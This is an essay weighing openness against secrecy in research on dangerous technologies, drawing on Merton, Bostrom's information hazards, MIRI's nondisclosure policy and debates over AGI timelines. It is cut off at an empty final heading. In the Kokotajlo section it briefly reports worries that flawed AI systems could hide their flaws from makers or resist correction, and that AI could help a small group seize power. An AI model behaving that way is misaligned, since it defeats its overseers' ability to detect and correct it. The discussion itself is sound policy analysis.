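# Should researchers on dangerous technologies disclose all their reasoning, and when is secrecy justified?

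## What a researcher can disclose or withhold

Researchers normally publish what they find and explain how they found it. Some who work on dangerous technologies hesitate because they believe a finding, or even their reasons for worrying about it, could help someone cause a catastrophe. Nuclear physicists, computer security specialists and synthetic biologists have long argued about this. In 2002, for instance, a paper by Cello and colleagues describing how they had synthesised poliovirus raised fears of bioterrorism. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, recalls that case and wants researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, to have the same debate.

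A researcher has several separate things to disclose and can release some while withholding others, so the usual description of the choice as openness against secrecy is too coarse to be much use. Suppose a small group of researchers notices that combining two published techniques, A and B, would make a catastrophic capability cheap to develop. Nobody has said so in print. The group has discussed the matter for months and written several drafts. Most members are fairly sure the combination would work, but one thinks it would fail in practice.

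### Six things the group could disclose

| What the group could disclose | In the example | What a hostile reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | A cheap route to this capability exists | That the route is worth looking for |
| The confidence in it | About 80%, with one member dissenting | How much effort to risk on the search |
| The reasons for it | A and B fit together, and why | The route |
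| The drafts and discussions | Variants the group considered and dropped, and who doubted what | Which dead ends to avoid |
| The existence of secret work | The group is studying something it will not describe | That people with these specialisms have found something |
| The group's conduct | Whether it ran an experiment, how it stores its notes, whether a draft went to the wrong address | Usually little about the route, though perhaps where security is weak |

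The reasoning is the hardest part to disclose safely. In ordinary research, readers need it to check the conclusion, and publishing it does no harm. Here, the argument that A and B fit together also explains how to fit them together, so readers cannot check it without learning how to do it.

The group can easily disclose a conclusion without disclosing how confident it is in it. If it announces that a cheap route exists but doesn't mention that one member dissented, readers will be too sure of the conclusion. In *Shedding light on keeping people in the dark*, the philosopher Don Fallis defines keeping someone in the dark as intentionally causing them not to have a true belief, and he extends the definition to degrees of belief. Under the extended definition, the group can keep readers in the dark about its doubts while telling them its conclusion.

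Conduct is the easiest of the six to disclose safely. A laboratory can report that a draft leaked without repeating its contents. An accident report may still reveal something about the kind of work under way, but a group that hides its accidents will find it hard to justify that secrecy by arguing that its findings are dangerous.

A researcher can also disclose or withhold each of the six to different degrees. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides any release into content, timing and distribution. A researcher might therefore withhold the reasons permanently, until a defence exists, or from everyone except a few specialists. The AI company Conjecture has an internal *Information Hazard Policy* under which staff sort information into public, private and secret. The policy advises them to use "private" sparingly, since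 it is often unclear who belongs to the group that shares a private item.

Hagendorff grades the content of a disclosure on an eight-grade scale, from the mere idea, through outlines of the program, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code, to a ready-made product. The fewer details a researcher shares, the more skill someone needs to misuse the work. The scale covers only technical material, so a laboratory could stay at the lowest grade for every finding and still publish how confident it is, what accidents it has had and the fact that it keeps secrets.

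### Why science came to expect openness

*From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) describes a medieval Europe in which nearly everything favoured secrecy. Learned men thought ordinary people unfit for knowledge that gave power over nature, alchemists guarded their work, guilds bound craftsmen to silence, and merchants hid their trade routes. Scholars became more open in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. David, an economic historian, attributes this partly to patronage. Princes who paid for natural philosophers could not judge their increasingly mathematical work, so they relied on the reputations philosophers won in open rivalry with one another.

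The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the resulting norm in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He called it "communism", in the sense of common ownership, and listed it among four norms that scientists hold to be binding. Under this norm, findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. This explains why scientists care so much about priority, meaning who found something first. Newton and Leibniz, for example, quarrelled over credit for the calculus.

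Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example of a violator is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished but seems to have had no selfish motive. Scientists admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton held that the modesty was "seriously misplaced" and observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior purpose. The members of the group in the example also gain nothing by their silence, but under Merton's norm that does not excuse them.

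The norm also has practical benefits. Merton thought scientists were honest because rivals could test their results, and he considered this policing stricter than in any other occupation. He also believed that fraud was virtually absent from science, which few would say today. David adds the economic argument that disclosure is in scientists' own interest if credit goes to whoever publishes first. Other researchers then waste less effort on problems someone has already solved, and they can quickly repeat a new result to see whether it holds.

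Science has nonetheless allowed exceptions. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) lists many kinds of ignorance that people deliberately maintain without controversy. Journals conceal reviewers' names, doctors protect patients' identities, and researchers keep certain facts from trial participants to measure the placebo effect. Firms also keep trade secrets, and states keep military secrets.

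Most of these practices hide a name or delay the release of a fact, but leave the finding and the argument for it open to everyone. Trade and military secrecy do hide findings, but David treats commercial and defence research as separate spheres with their own rules. Merton recognised that scientific openness clashes with commerce, and cited an American court's ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". He also noted that some scientists had begun to patent their work to keep it available. The list offers little precedent for a university researcher who withholds a finding to protect the public.

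### Information hazards and exfohazards

Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for this newer motive. He defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information, whether the information causes the harm directly or enables someone to cause it. The term excludes harm from false information. His typology has more than thirty entries, three of which are relevant here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even if a capable reader would have to fill in the details. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it, as with the atomic bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or fact that is already public.

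In the example, the detailed protocols for A and B are already published, so the group would add no new data. The suggestion to combine them is an idea hazard. Even if that suggestion had appeared in an obscure footnote, a prominent warning about it would be an attention hazard, because an attacker has many ways to do harm and must work out which are worth trying. Bostrom infers that the better defenders become at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

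Hiding an idea can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So the group takes some risk both by admitting that it has a secret and by keeping one that others may detect.

Bostrom catalogued possible harms from information. He did not try to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or to weigh them against its benefits. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

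The term is also very broad. It even covers the ending of a novel, which spoils the book for the person who hears it. Some writers on AI risk prefer a narrower word for cases like this one, "exfohazard", which means information that is safe within a small group but harmful if it spreads further. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI-risk models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives insights into AI capabilities as the main example. The combination of A and B fits the definition well, since the members can all know of it without harm to anyone.

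The same post proposes that a researcher who hears of a supposed exfohazard from a colleague should keep it quiet, even if she thinks the worry is absurd, unless she already knew of it or later discovers it independently. The rule makes people safer to confide in. It would also prevent the dissenting member of the group from publishing his reasons for thinking the combination would fail, if he learned of it from the others.

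### Silence and deception

A group that says nothing about A and B has not yet deceived anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person who merely lacks a true belief is ignorant, not mistaken. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception, which they call "negative deception". The traditional definition is more useful here because, under theirs, every deliberately hidden finding would be a deception.

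A group can deceive readers by withholding a reason, even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose the group publishes a paper that calls for limits on technique A and gives only general worries about misuse as its grounds. Readers will falsely believe that they have seen the real argument, and if the group intends this, it deceives them. It could instead say in the paper that it has a further reason which it will not publish. Readers would then know that a further reason exists, but not what it is. However, this would also reveal that secret work exists. If a journalist asks about a further reason and the group denies having one, the denial is a lie.

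Scientists are more open than most people to the charge that withholding information is deceptive. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher James Edwin Mahon discusses a remark by his colleague Thomas Carson that withholding information can amount to deception when people clearly expect to receive it, or when a promise or professional duty requires disclosure. Merton's norm creates such an expectation. Readers of a scientific paper tend to assume that the reasons it gives are the reasons its authors have.

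Philosophers disagree about whether honest silence needs a justification. Sissela Bok, who wrote a book on the ethics of secrets, held that every lie needs one but some secrets do not. Mahon thinks every secret needs one, though often a weak one is enough. He argues that someone who withholds a relevant fact in conversation would want to hear it if the positions were reversed, so she treats her listener as less deserving than herself.

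By this argument, a member of the public might well prefer that nobody publish the group's reasons, if she understood that attackers could read them too. She would be much less likely to want the group to hide that it had lost a draft.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not separate these motives. It includes both the enemy hazard, in which information strengthens someone who threatens us, and the intellectual property hazard, in which a rival firm obtains what a company knows and weakens its position. Both fit the definition because the spread of true information can harm someone. A company can therefore correctly call its trade secrets information hazards under this definition, while the public thinks it is warning of a catastrophe.

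Outsiders often cannot tell which motive led a researcher to withhold something. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, citing concerns about malicious use. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that some researchers supported the decision, while the computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that it was either futile or a way of creating hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya also warn that laboratories could use misuse as an excuse for withholding advances. A researcher can also have more than one motive. If the group in the example worked for a firm that sells products based on technique A, it might stay silent both to protect strangers from an attack and to prevent a fall in the firm's sales.

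### The question and three answers

When a finding, or the reasoning behind it, might help someone cause a catastrophe, which of the six things must researchers disclose to the public, in how much detail, and how soon? Who may check what they withhold?

People often confuse two demands. The weaker is to publish results, which the group could minimally meet by announcing that a cheap route exists. The stronger is the full transparency norm, the rule that researchers should publish their conclusions together with all the reasons and doubts behind them. To meet it, the group would have to publish the combination of A and B, its 80% confidence and the dissenting member's objection. Merton's norm concerns findings, and David reads it as covering methods too, but a scientist can satisfy either version without recording every doubt. The full transparency norm does not require a transcript. The group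 could hold private deliberation, meaning discussions that participants expect to stay unpublished, and afterwards publish every reason and doubt that came up.

There are three competing positions on disclosure. Supporters of full disclosure would apply the norm of full transparency to dangerous subjects too, because outsiders can neither correct nor trust reasoning they cannot see. Supporters of nondisclosure by default would keep results internal unless someone decides to release them, because nobody can take back a published idea. Supporters of selective disclosure would decide finding by finding, releasing information in forms and to audiences that help defenders more than attackers.

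Some of the disagreement is about values, since a person may value openness for its own sake and reject any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that more of it comes from differing beliefs about the world. People disagree about how the danger of misuse compares with the danger of a few wealthy laboratories and states gaining control of a technology, whether withholding achieves much when another group may soon make the same discovery, and whether far more harmful capabilities are close enough that researchers should start practising restraint before they need it.

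## The case for disclosing all reasoning

Supporters of full disclosure argue on behalf of outsiders, who must decide whether to believe a warning. Jessica Taylor, who had worked as an AI safety researcher, gave an example in a 2019 post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. A timeline here is a forecast of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people. In Taylor's example, an organisation says that AGI is probably near, but that many of its reasons are secret because publishing them would be dangerous.

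### A warning that outsiders cannot test

An outsider who doubts an organisation's forecast can ask for its reasons, but if the organisation replies that it cannot safely share them, she can check that claim only by reading them. An organisation with no evidence can make the same statement as one with excellent secret evidence, and neither risks much until the forecast date passes.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how little such a statement is worth:

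odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim, if AGI is near) / P(claim, if AGI is not near)

Suppose the outsider starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. She is sure the organisation would claim that AGI is near if it were, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it would make the same claim if it were not. The claim is therefore 1.25 times as likely if AGI is near, which raises her estimate from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose the organisation publishes its argument and hostile experts examine it. If a sound argument survives this nine times in ten and an unsound one only once in ten, survival multiplies her original odds by 9 and raises her estimate from 10% to 50%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a published argument can persuade her because it could have failed.

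An organisation might make the claim when it isn't true in order to gain money or deference. A donor who thinks AGI is near has reason to give now, and to give to whoever seems to know most about it. People who believe that an organisation has seen something they haven't will tend to let it set the strategy. One commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they benefit from announcing that a technology brings great opportunities and great risks.

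Outsiders can also credit an organisation with better reasons than it has. Another commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the American government said would save money. This was plainly implausible, so Soviet planners assumed that the decision had a secret purpose, and built a copy to be ready when that purpose emerged. The commenter told the story as a warning that a strategy can reveal the facts behind it. But there was no secret purpose, so the story is at least as good a warning about deference.

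Secrecy also distorts public debate. Taylor said that she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for near AGI had merit. A critic saw this as part of a general problem, in which people who think a danger is slight publish their reasons while people who think it is grave keep quiet. Suppose Alice believes that terrorists could make a biological weapon fairly easily, and someone publishes an essay arguing that this is very hard and that countermeasures waste money. Alice could refute the essay only by explaining how to make the weapon, so she doesn't respond. The public then reads only one side of the argument, which is the wrong side if Alice is right.

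### Bias in both directions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected to Taylor's post on several grounds, including its use of the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that what a fraudster consciously intends matters less than the scheme. She said she did not know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying to his investors, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way.

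Alexander's more damaging point was that Taylor had counted the biases on only one side. He compared her argument to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements sway its voters, without asking whether they also sway Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay to prove a bias towards distant forecasts. Another commenter offered evidence that could have supported such an essay. Prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were then saying that AGI was far off. Many in the field remembered funding collapsing after earlier periods of hype, and thought long forecasts more respectable. Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinion and said one could model it along with the other distortions.

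Alexander is right that a motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false, but that gives an outsider no reason to believe the claim whose reasoning is secret. If researchers on both sides would make their claims whether or not they were true, she should ignore both claims and return to her original estimate of 10%. Only the arguments could then change her estimate, and only one side has published its arguments.

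### When the secret claim turns out to be right

AI has since progressed much faster than the post's sceptical readers expected. Six years later, one commenter admitted to having been "way too bearish" about its practical effects. The commenter now thought that the people who talked AI up in 2019 had been right that the world underrated it, whatever their incentives and even though some of their arguments were bad.

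This weakens Taylor's case because it removes much of the suspicion. Anyone who inferred from the secrecy and the incentives that the forecast was probably false made a mistake. But the narrower complaint still holds. An outsider who moved from 10% to 12% in 2019 reasoned correctly from the evidence she had, and later events don't change that. They also give her little help in deciding whom to trust next, because an organisation with real secret evidence and one that was bluffing would both have said "soon", and both would have been right.

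In one respect the outcome strengthens the case for disclosure. The organisation's secrecy would have done the public little harm beyond some misdirected donations if it had been wrong. But if it was right and had good reasons, withholding them left people free to dismiss a true warning, and they lost years in which they could have prepared.

Something like this may have happened in 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) whether anyone with short timelines, meaning they expected AGI soon, had ever controlled substantial money at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He believed its working forecast in 2020 was a median of about 30 years to AGI. One respondent recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom the funder treated as senior advisers on AI, or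 at least worked with closely. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded that nobody repeat this. They feared that others would hear that AI was important to get into but not that it was dangerous.

This is one person's memory of a private event, and nobody can check it. If it is accurate, the advisers withheld their conclusion as well as their reasons. Another participant, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky about the 30-year median but thought it had made little difference to technical grants, because funders mostly plan for the early scenarios. But outsiders had only the public forecast to rely on.

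Researchers could publish reasoning on the same subject when they chose to. In her first Substack post, Helen Toner recalls an 8,500-word piece from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was above 10%. Anyone who disagreed could say which step was wrong.

### A few dozen people judging safety

Daniel Kokotajlo is more worried about insiders, who may be wrong about whether the system they have built is safe, than about Taylor's outsider, who wants to know whether to believe a forecast. The AI Futures Project published his argument in April 2025 as *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

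He guesses that three to nine months now typically pass between a leading company first having a new AI capability and telling the public about it. Once a company has AGI, he expects its leaders to lengthen this delay because they will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and a government that might shut them down. He also expects secrecy to be easier than it is now, because AI will be doing much of the research and fewer people will need to know. Meanwhile, he expects the company to use the AGI to build more powerful systems.

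So only a few dozen people will be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected White House officials will read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo thinks even self-serving executives would involve the president, because a president they hadn't told might side with a whistleblower and close the project. If they had already persuaded the president to guard the project against China, the president would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Neither the company nor the White House would want to involve many outside experts, because any of them could leak information.

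Kokotajlo compares this to a moment in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, when some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He says an AGI project will have disputes with similar stakes, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation", since nobody has laws of cognition to match the laws of physics. Some flaws in an AI system would also lead it to hide them from its makers or resist correction. If a system is more capable than its makers and they have given it wide access, one such flaw could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo predicts that the small group would most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believed to be safe.

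He sees another danger if the group got it right, because the same few people would then control systems that could help them take over the US government, and later the world. He doesn't assume they are villains. They might just worry that if they gave up power they would face trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

His remedy is to make the safety argument public. Companies would:

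- post their best internal results on measures of capability once their systems passed a set threshold
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- publish and update a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without approval

Kokotajlo estimates that disclosure would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. He doesn't derive the range, but if ten thousand researchers joined a few dozen insiders, the headcount would rise a few hundredfold. Most of the newcomers would have other work and would know the system less well than its builders, so the gain in useful scrutiny would be smaller, though it could still be large.

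Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view. He thought openness would start a race that the least careful company would win, and that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. He also thinks he underestimated the danger of concentrated power, and that even good people would face temptation in the chaos he expects.

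He also came to see that he had been wrong to treat full disclosure as the only alternative to secrecy. He would publish the reasoning about a model's safety but withhold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can run it, including terrorists. This works because an argument that a system is safe mostly doesn't explain how to build one.

### Whether publicity helps rivals

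A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out that the argument about spies fits China much better than it fits other American companies. Those companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a lot from the disclosures. A competitor can learn from a published capability score which line of research works, and can use the score to help raise money to pursue it. Access to a model could let someone train a cheaper one on its outputs.

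Another participant answered that one should judge the proposal as a rule binding every company. A company that disclosed alone would help its rivals, but if all of them disclosed, the effect on safety would depend on whether companies spend less on it when the race is closer. This participant also suspected that people in the industry and its investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss the same information as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first commenter granted some of this but worried that careful companies may well guard their secrets better than reckless ones, in which case a disclosure rule would mainly transfer knowledge from the careful to the reckless.

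The argument depends on how much faster rivals would move, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate the harm, especially company leaders and officials, but he says he is less confident in his policies than in his diagnosis.

Publicity would do less to limit concentrated power than Kokotajlo's argument may suggest. He concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. One critic went further and argued that whoever chooses an AI's goals holds the power, so a company that faithfully informed the president would merely hand that power to him. An informed public could protest earlier, which may deter a seizure of power, but it would have no vote on the decisions.

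### Openness as a source of strength

The idea that a society can gain more from openness than its enemies do is much older than AI. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the Anglo-American bomb project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, and soon began to argue that secrecy about it would be ruinous. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr published the memoranda he had written for American leaders since 1944.

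Bohr told President Roosevelt that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage from the bomb "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He thought nations would otherwise arm in secret out of fear of one another. Preventing this would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international supervision of every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He knew this was a great deal to ask, and thought states would agree only if they were all guaranteed common security in return.

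In 1948 Niels Bohr suggested to the Secretary of State that the United States offer mutual openness, since it had the most valuable information to share. He thought the offer would help even if the Soviet Union refused, because refusing would amount to admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. Robert Oppenheimer, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1964, said Bohr understood that an open world would not be quite in character for the Soviet Union, and so wanted to consult the Soviets very early.

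Bohr's openness had limits. Writing about the control of atomic energy, Oppenheimer recalled him saying that people need privacy to make mistakes and correct them, but that anything that might threaten the security of the world must be open to the world. Under that principle, a laboratory would have to disclose that it was building a weapon, but not every doubt its members voiced. Bohr also argued his case privately for six years, and went public only in 1950, after those efforts had failed and talks at the United Nations had stalled.

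No government tried his proposal in his time, but events decades later partly support it. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov with several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. He argues that these initiatives made it easier to end the arms race. By then, however, the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted openness.

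Bohr hoped that openness would build trust between states. The American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country would gain from openness even if its rival disclosed nothing in return. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepts that adversaries read whatever the public reads, but claims that a democracy gains more from openness than they do.

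Technical progress, in his account, depends on trying new ideas and eliminating errors, and secrecy slows both. An inventor whose superiors reject an idea can normally win support for it elsewhere, but not if the project is secret. People correct ordinary errors without embarrassment, but some errors are "cherished" because powerful people have staked money or reputation on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger faction wins. People also learn to use secrecy to hide waste and failure, and the habit spreads.

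Kantrowitz has to explain why the Manhattan Project and other secret wartime efforts succeeded, and he answers that secrecy corrupts slowly. Scientists who come together in an emergency bring the habits of open science with them, so secrecy can work for a while. He was convinced that the war would have gone very differently if the United States had entered it with a mature system of secrecy.

Kantrowitz's most interesting evidence comes from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes by a handful of mathematicians who had no access to the agency's secrets. He feared that their work would show other countries that their own codes were weak, or would produce codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA believed the best secret programmes abroad would miss things that a few people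 working in the open would find, and he saw no reason why the agency's own programme would be any different.

The rest of the essay offers few cases. Kantrowitz observes that technology advanced fastest in the most open countries, but those countries were also richer and had freer markets. Private companies develop most of their products in secret, and many do so well. Some secret government agencies have worked for decades without obvious collapse, although outsiders would probably struggle to tell if they were failing. Kantrowitz admits that researchers, himself included, have a strong bias towards openness because they owe their careers to publication.

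He would also keep some secrets, and he considered submarine positions an easy case. On missile defence, he wanted to hide the designs of decoys that an attacker might use to fool the system, but make public the basic research on whether decoys could work at all.

### What supporters of full disclosure must show

The full transparency norm is stricter than what Bohr, Kantrowitz or Kokotajlo called for, since it has no exception for decoy designs or private mistakes. Supporters who defend it for findings that could help someone cause a catastrophe need to show that outsiders would catch errors the insiders had missed, and that the insiders would then act on the correction. Kokotajlo's multiplier measures only how many people could look at a safety case, not how many would find something new or whether a company in a hurry would listen.

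Supporters of disclosure must also show that attackers would gain less from the reasoning than everyone else. This is plausible for a safety case, or for a fact that a hostile government has already stolen. It is much harder to show for the group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B. Kantrowitz could separate research on decoys from the design of a decoy, but the group can't explain its reasoning without also explaining how to combine the techniques. A supporter could reply that someone else would soon have the same idea, but the case for disclosure would then depend on how soon.

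Limited disclosure might also provide most of the benefits of full disclosure. A group could publish its forecast and the harmless part of its reasoning, or let an arbiter both sides trust read the rest. If that gave Taylor's outsider enough to judge by, full disclosure would add danger for little benefit, so its supporters have to explain why limited disclosure would not be enough.

Finally, advocates of full disclosure have to assume that people reason as well when they must publish every doubt as they do in private. A group member who thinks combining A and B would fail might not say so if he expected to see his objection in print. The published record would then lack the objection that readers most needed.

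## The case for withholding research by default

Researchers who expect to publish all their doubts may keep some to themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, came to believe that this expectation does even more damage by stopping researchers from having some ideas in the first place. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings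 openly.

Under Merton's norm a scientist needs a reason to withhold a finding. MIRI's researchers would now need a reason to release one.

### Five reasons to stay quiet

MIRI called its work "deconfusion", by which Soares meant making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he understood it because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. MIRI hoped to work out better concepts for ideas such as "optimisation". It was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which developers train modern AI systems through many small corrections, whose results people could understand and align.

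Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry, because it thought AI might wipe out humanity.
- Half-confused thoughts would not be much use to outsiders.
- Researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to write for a wide audience or justify their intuitions to it.
- Insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
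- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others would apply to any group whose work is immature, and they justify delaying the writing more than a rule of secrecy. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electromagnetism. Most scientists could skip them and wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. But Maxwell found those equations by reading Faraday, so the comparison also suggests that withholding MIRI's notes could prevent someone else from making a similar advance.

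### Ideas whose uses nobody can foresee

The argument about danger depends on how hard it is to tell a harmless insight from a harmful one. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. One, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make calculations faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible.

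Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI in a way nobody had foreseen. Soares thought MIRI could not predict which kind of insight it would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time, while it worked out where each insight led.

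Probability theory also shows how long the delay might need to be. Mathematicians developed it centuries before anyone built a machine that could recognise a cat, and no review board would have seen the connection after five or ten years. If the uses of an idea are that unpredictable, waiting a few years reveals little about them. Soares accepted that delay gives other researchers less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

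Soares also accepted that the danger would be smaller if AGI was near. If existing methods were almost enough to build it, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence work on making AI systems more capable. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. He said he was describing his beliefs, not making an argument that should persuade any rational person.

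### Walls inside researchers' heads

Many MIRI researchers, including Soares, reported that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They usually hadn't, because doing so took effort. Soares argued that someone who tries to have only publishable ideas must avoid every idea that is "only probably safe", and that those ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

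MIRI therefore held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone knew that no ideas would be shared outside without a long, irritating procedure and everyone's support. Researchers said they thought more freely there and considered a wider range of ideas when brainstorming.

These reports are weak evidence because they came from people who already found the theory plausible and knew they were in a closed room, and Soares gave no comparison of what they produced in closed and open conditions. Experiments on private discussion test the effect more directly. The inhibition also came partly from MIRI's own beliefs, since a researcher who doubted that a theorem could endanger the world would have had less reason to feel inhibited.

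Even if the reports are accurate, they support private deliberation more than permanent secrecy. A group can talk in private, review the results afterwards and publish most of them. MIRI's case for keeping most results internal also needed the argument that nobody can foresee how they will be used.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and judge their abilities. Donors would see less of the work they funded, and scientists elsewhere could offer less criticism. He called the loss of collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks because money had become less scarce and other organisations were working to persuade the public. On balance, he predicted that the policy would significantly speed up research.

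### How much to withhold

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) asked everyone working on alignment to adopt a stricter policy than MIRI's, which had applied only to MIRI. Leake argued that almost any idea about AI might be an exfohazard (an idea that is dangerous to spread), and that trusted alignment researchers should share such ideas only in private. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it. An idea that helps both groups may therefore do more harm than good, and Leake thought that research very rarely helps alignment alone.

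Leake also rejected the defence that an idea is already public, since mentioning it again can still draw dangerous attention to it. Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for researchers to share their work privately, and said that those who could not keep their ideas to themselves should stop thinking about AI.

One critic replied with a rough calculation. At least ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If the two groups are equally good at research, then moving every safety researcher full time to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. Safety papers, which help capabilities only by accident, should speed it up even less. If withholding research slowed safety work by half, it would do much more harm than good.

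The calculation fails if safety researchers produce ideas that are unusually useful to AI companies. A defender of Leake's view gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. This helped OpenAI turn a program that only predicted text into a useful product. The critic doubted that the method had mattered so much, and the two did not settle the point.

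Others said that Leake overrated ideas. Researchers at leading companies already have more ideas than they can test, and they ignore most that come without experimental results. A safety researcher who is too frightened to investigate an insight may also keep overestimating it. The group that discovered how to combine techniques A and B could spend years guarding a combination that does not work.

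Leake retreated somewhat in the discussion, explaining that the purpose was to make people weigh the harm before publishing. Leake also thought it was usually good to publish research on which goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals.

Soares proposed something narrower in 2023 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI systems. He supported this research, guessed that it was not yet close to making AI much more capable, and thought that secrecy would stop a young field from growing. But he expected that researchers who understood AI well enough to make it safe would also find serious improvements in capability, and would need to stop sharing their work publicly before that happened. He wanted them to share results freely within a network of organisations that had promised not to use the results to build stronger AI. In the meantime, he thought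 it much more important to stop people publishing research directly about capabilities.

This plan avoids most of the drawbacks of immediate secrecy, but researchers would have to recognise when they were about to discover something dangerous. In 2018 Soares argued that this was very hard to predict.

Conjecture tried to turn the general worry about disclosure into rules an organisation could follow. It drew up its policy with comments from many outside researchers, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its staff must put each item in one of the policy's three categories, while a MIRI researcher could withhold a result without classifying it.

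### When a strategy gives away its reasons

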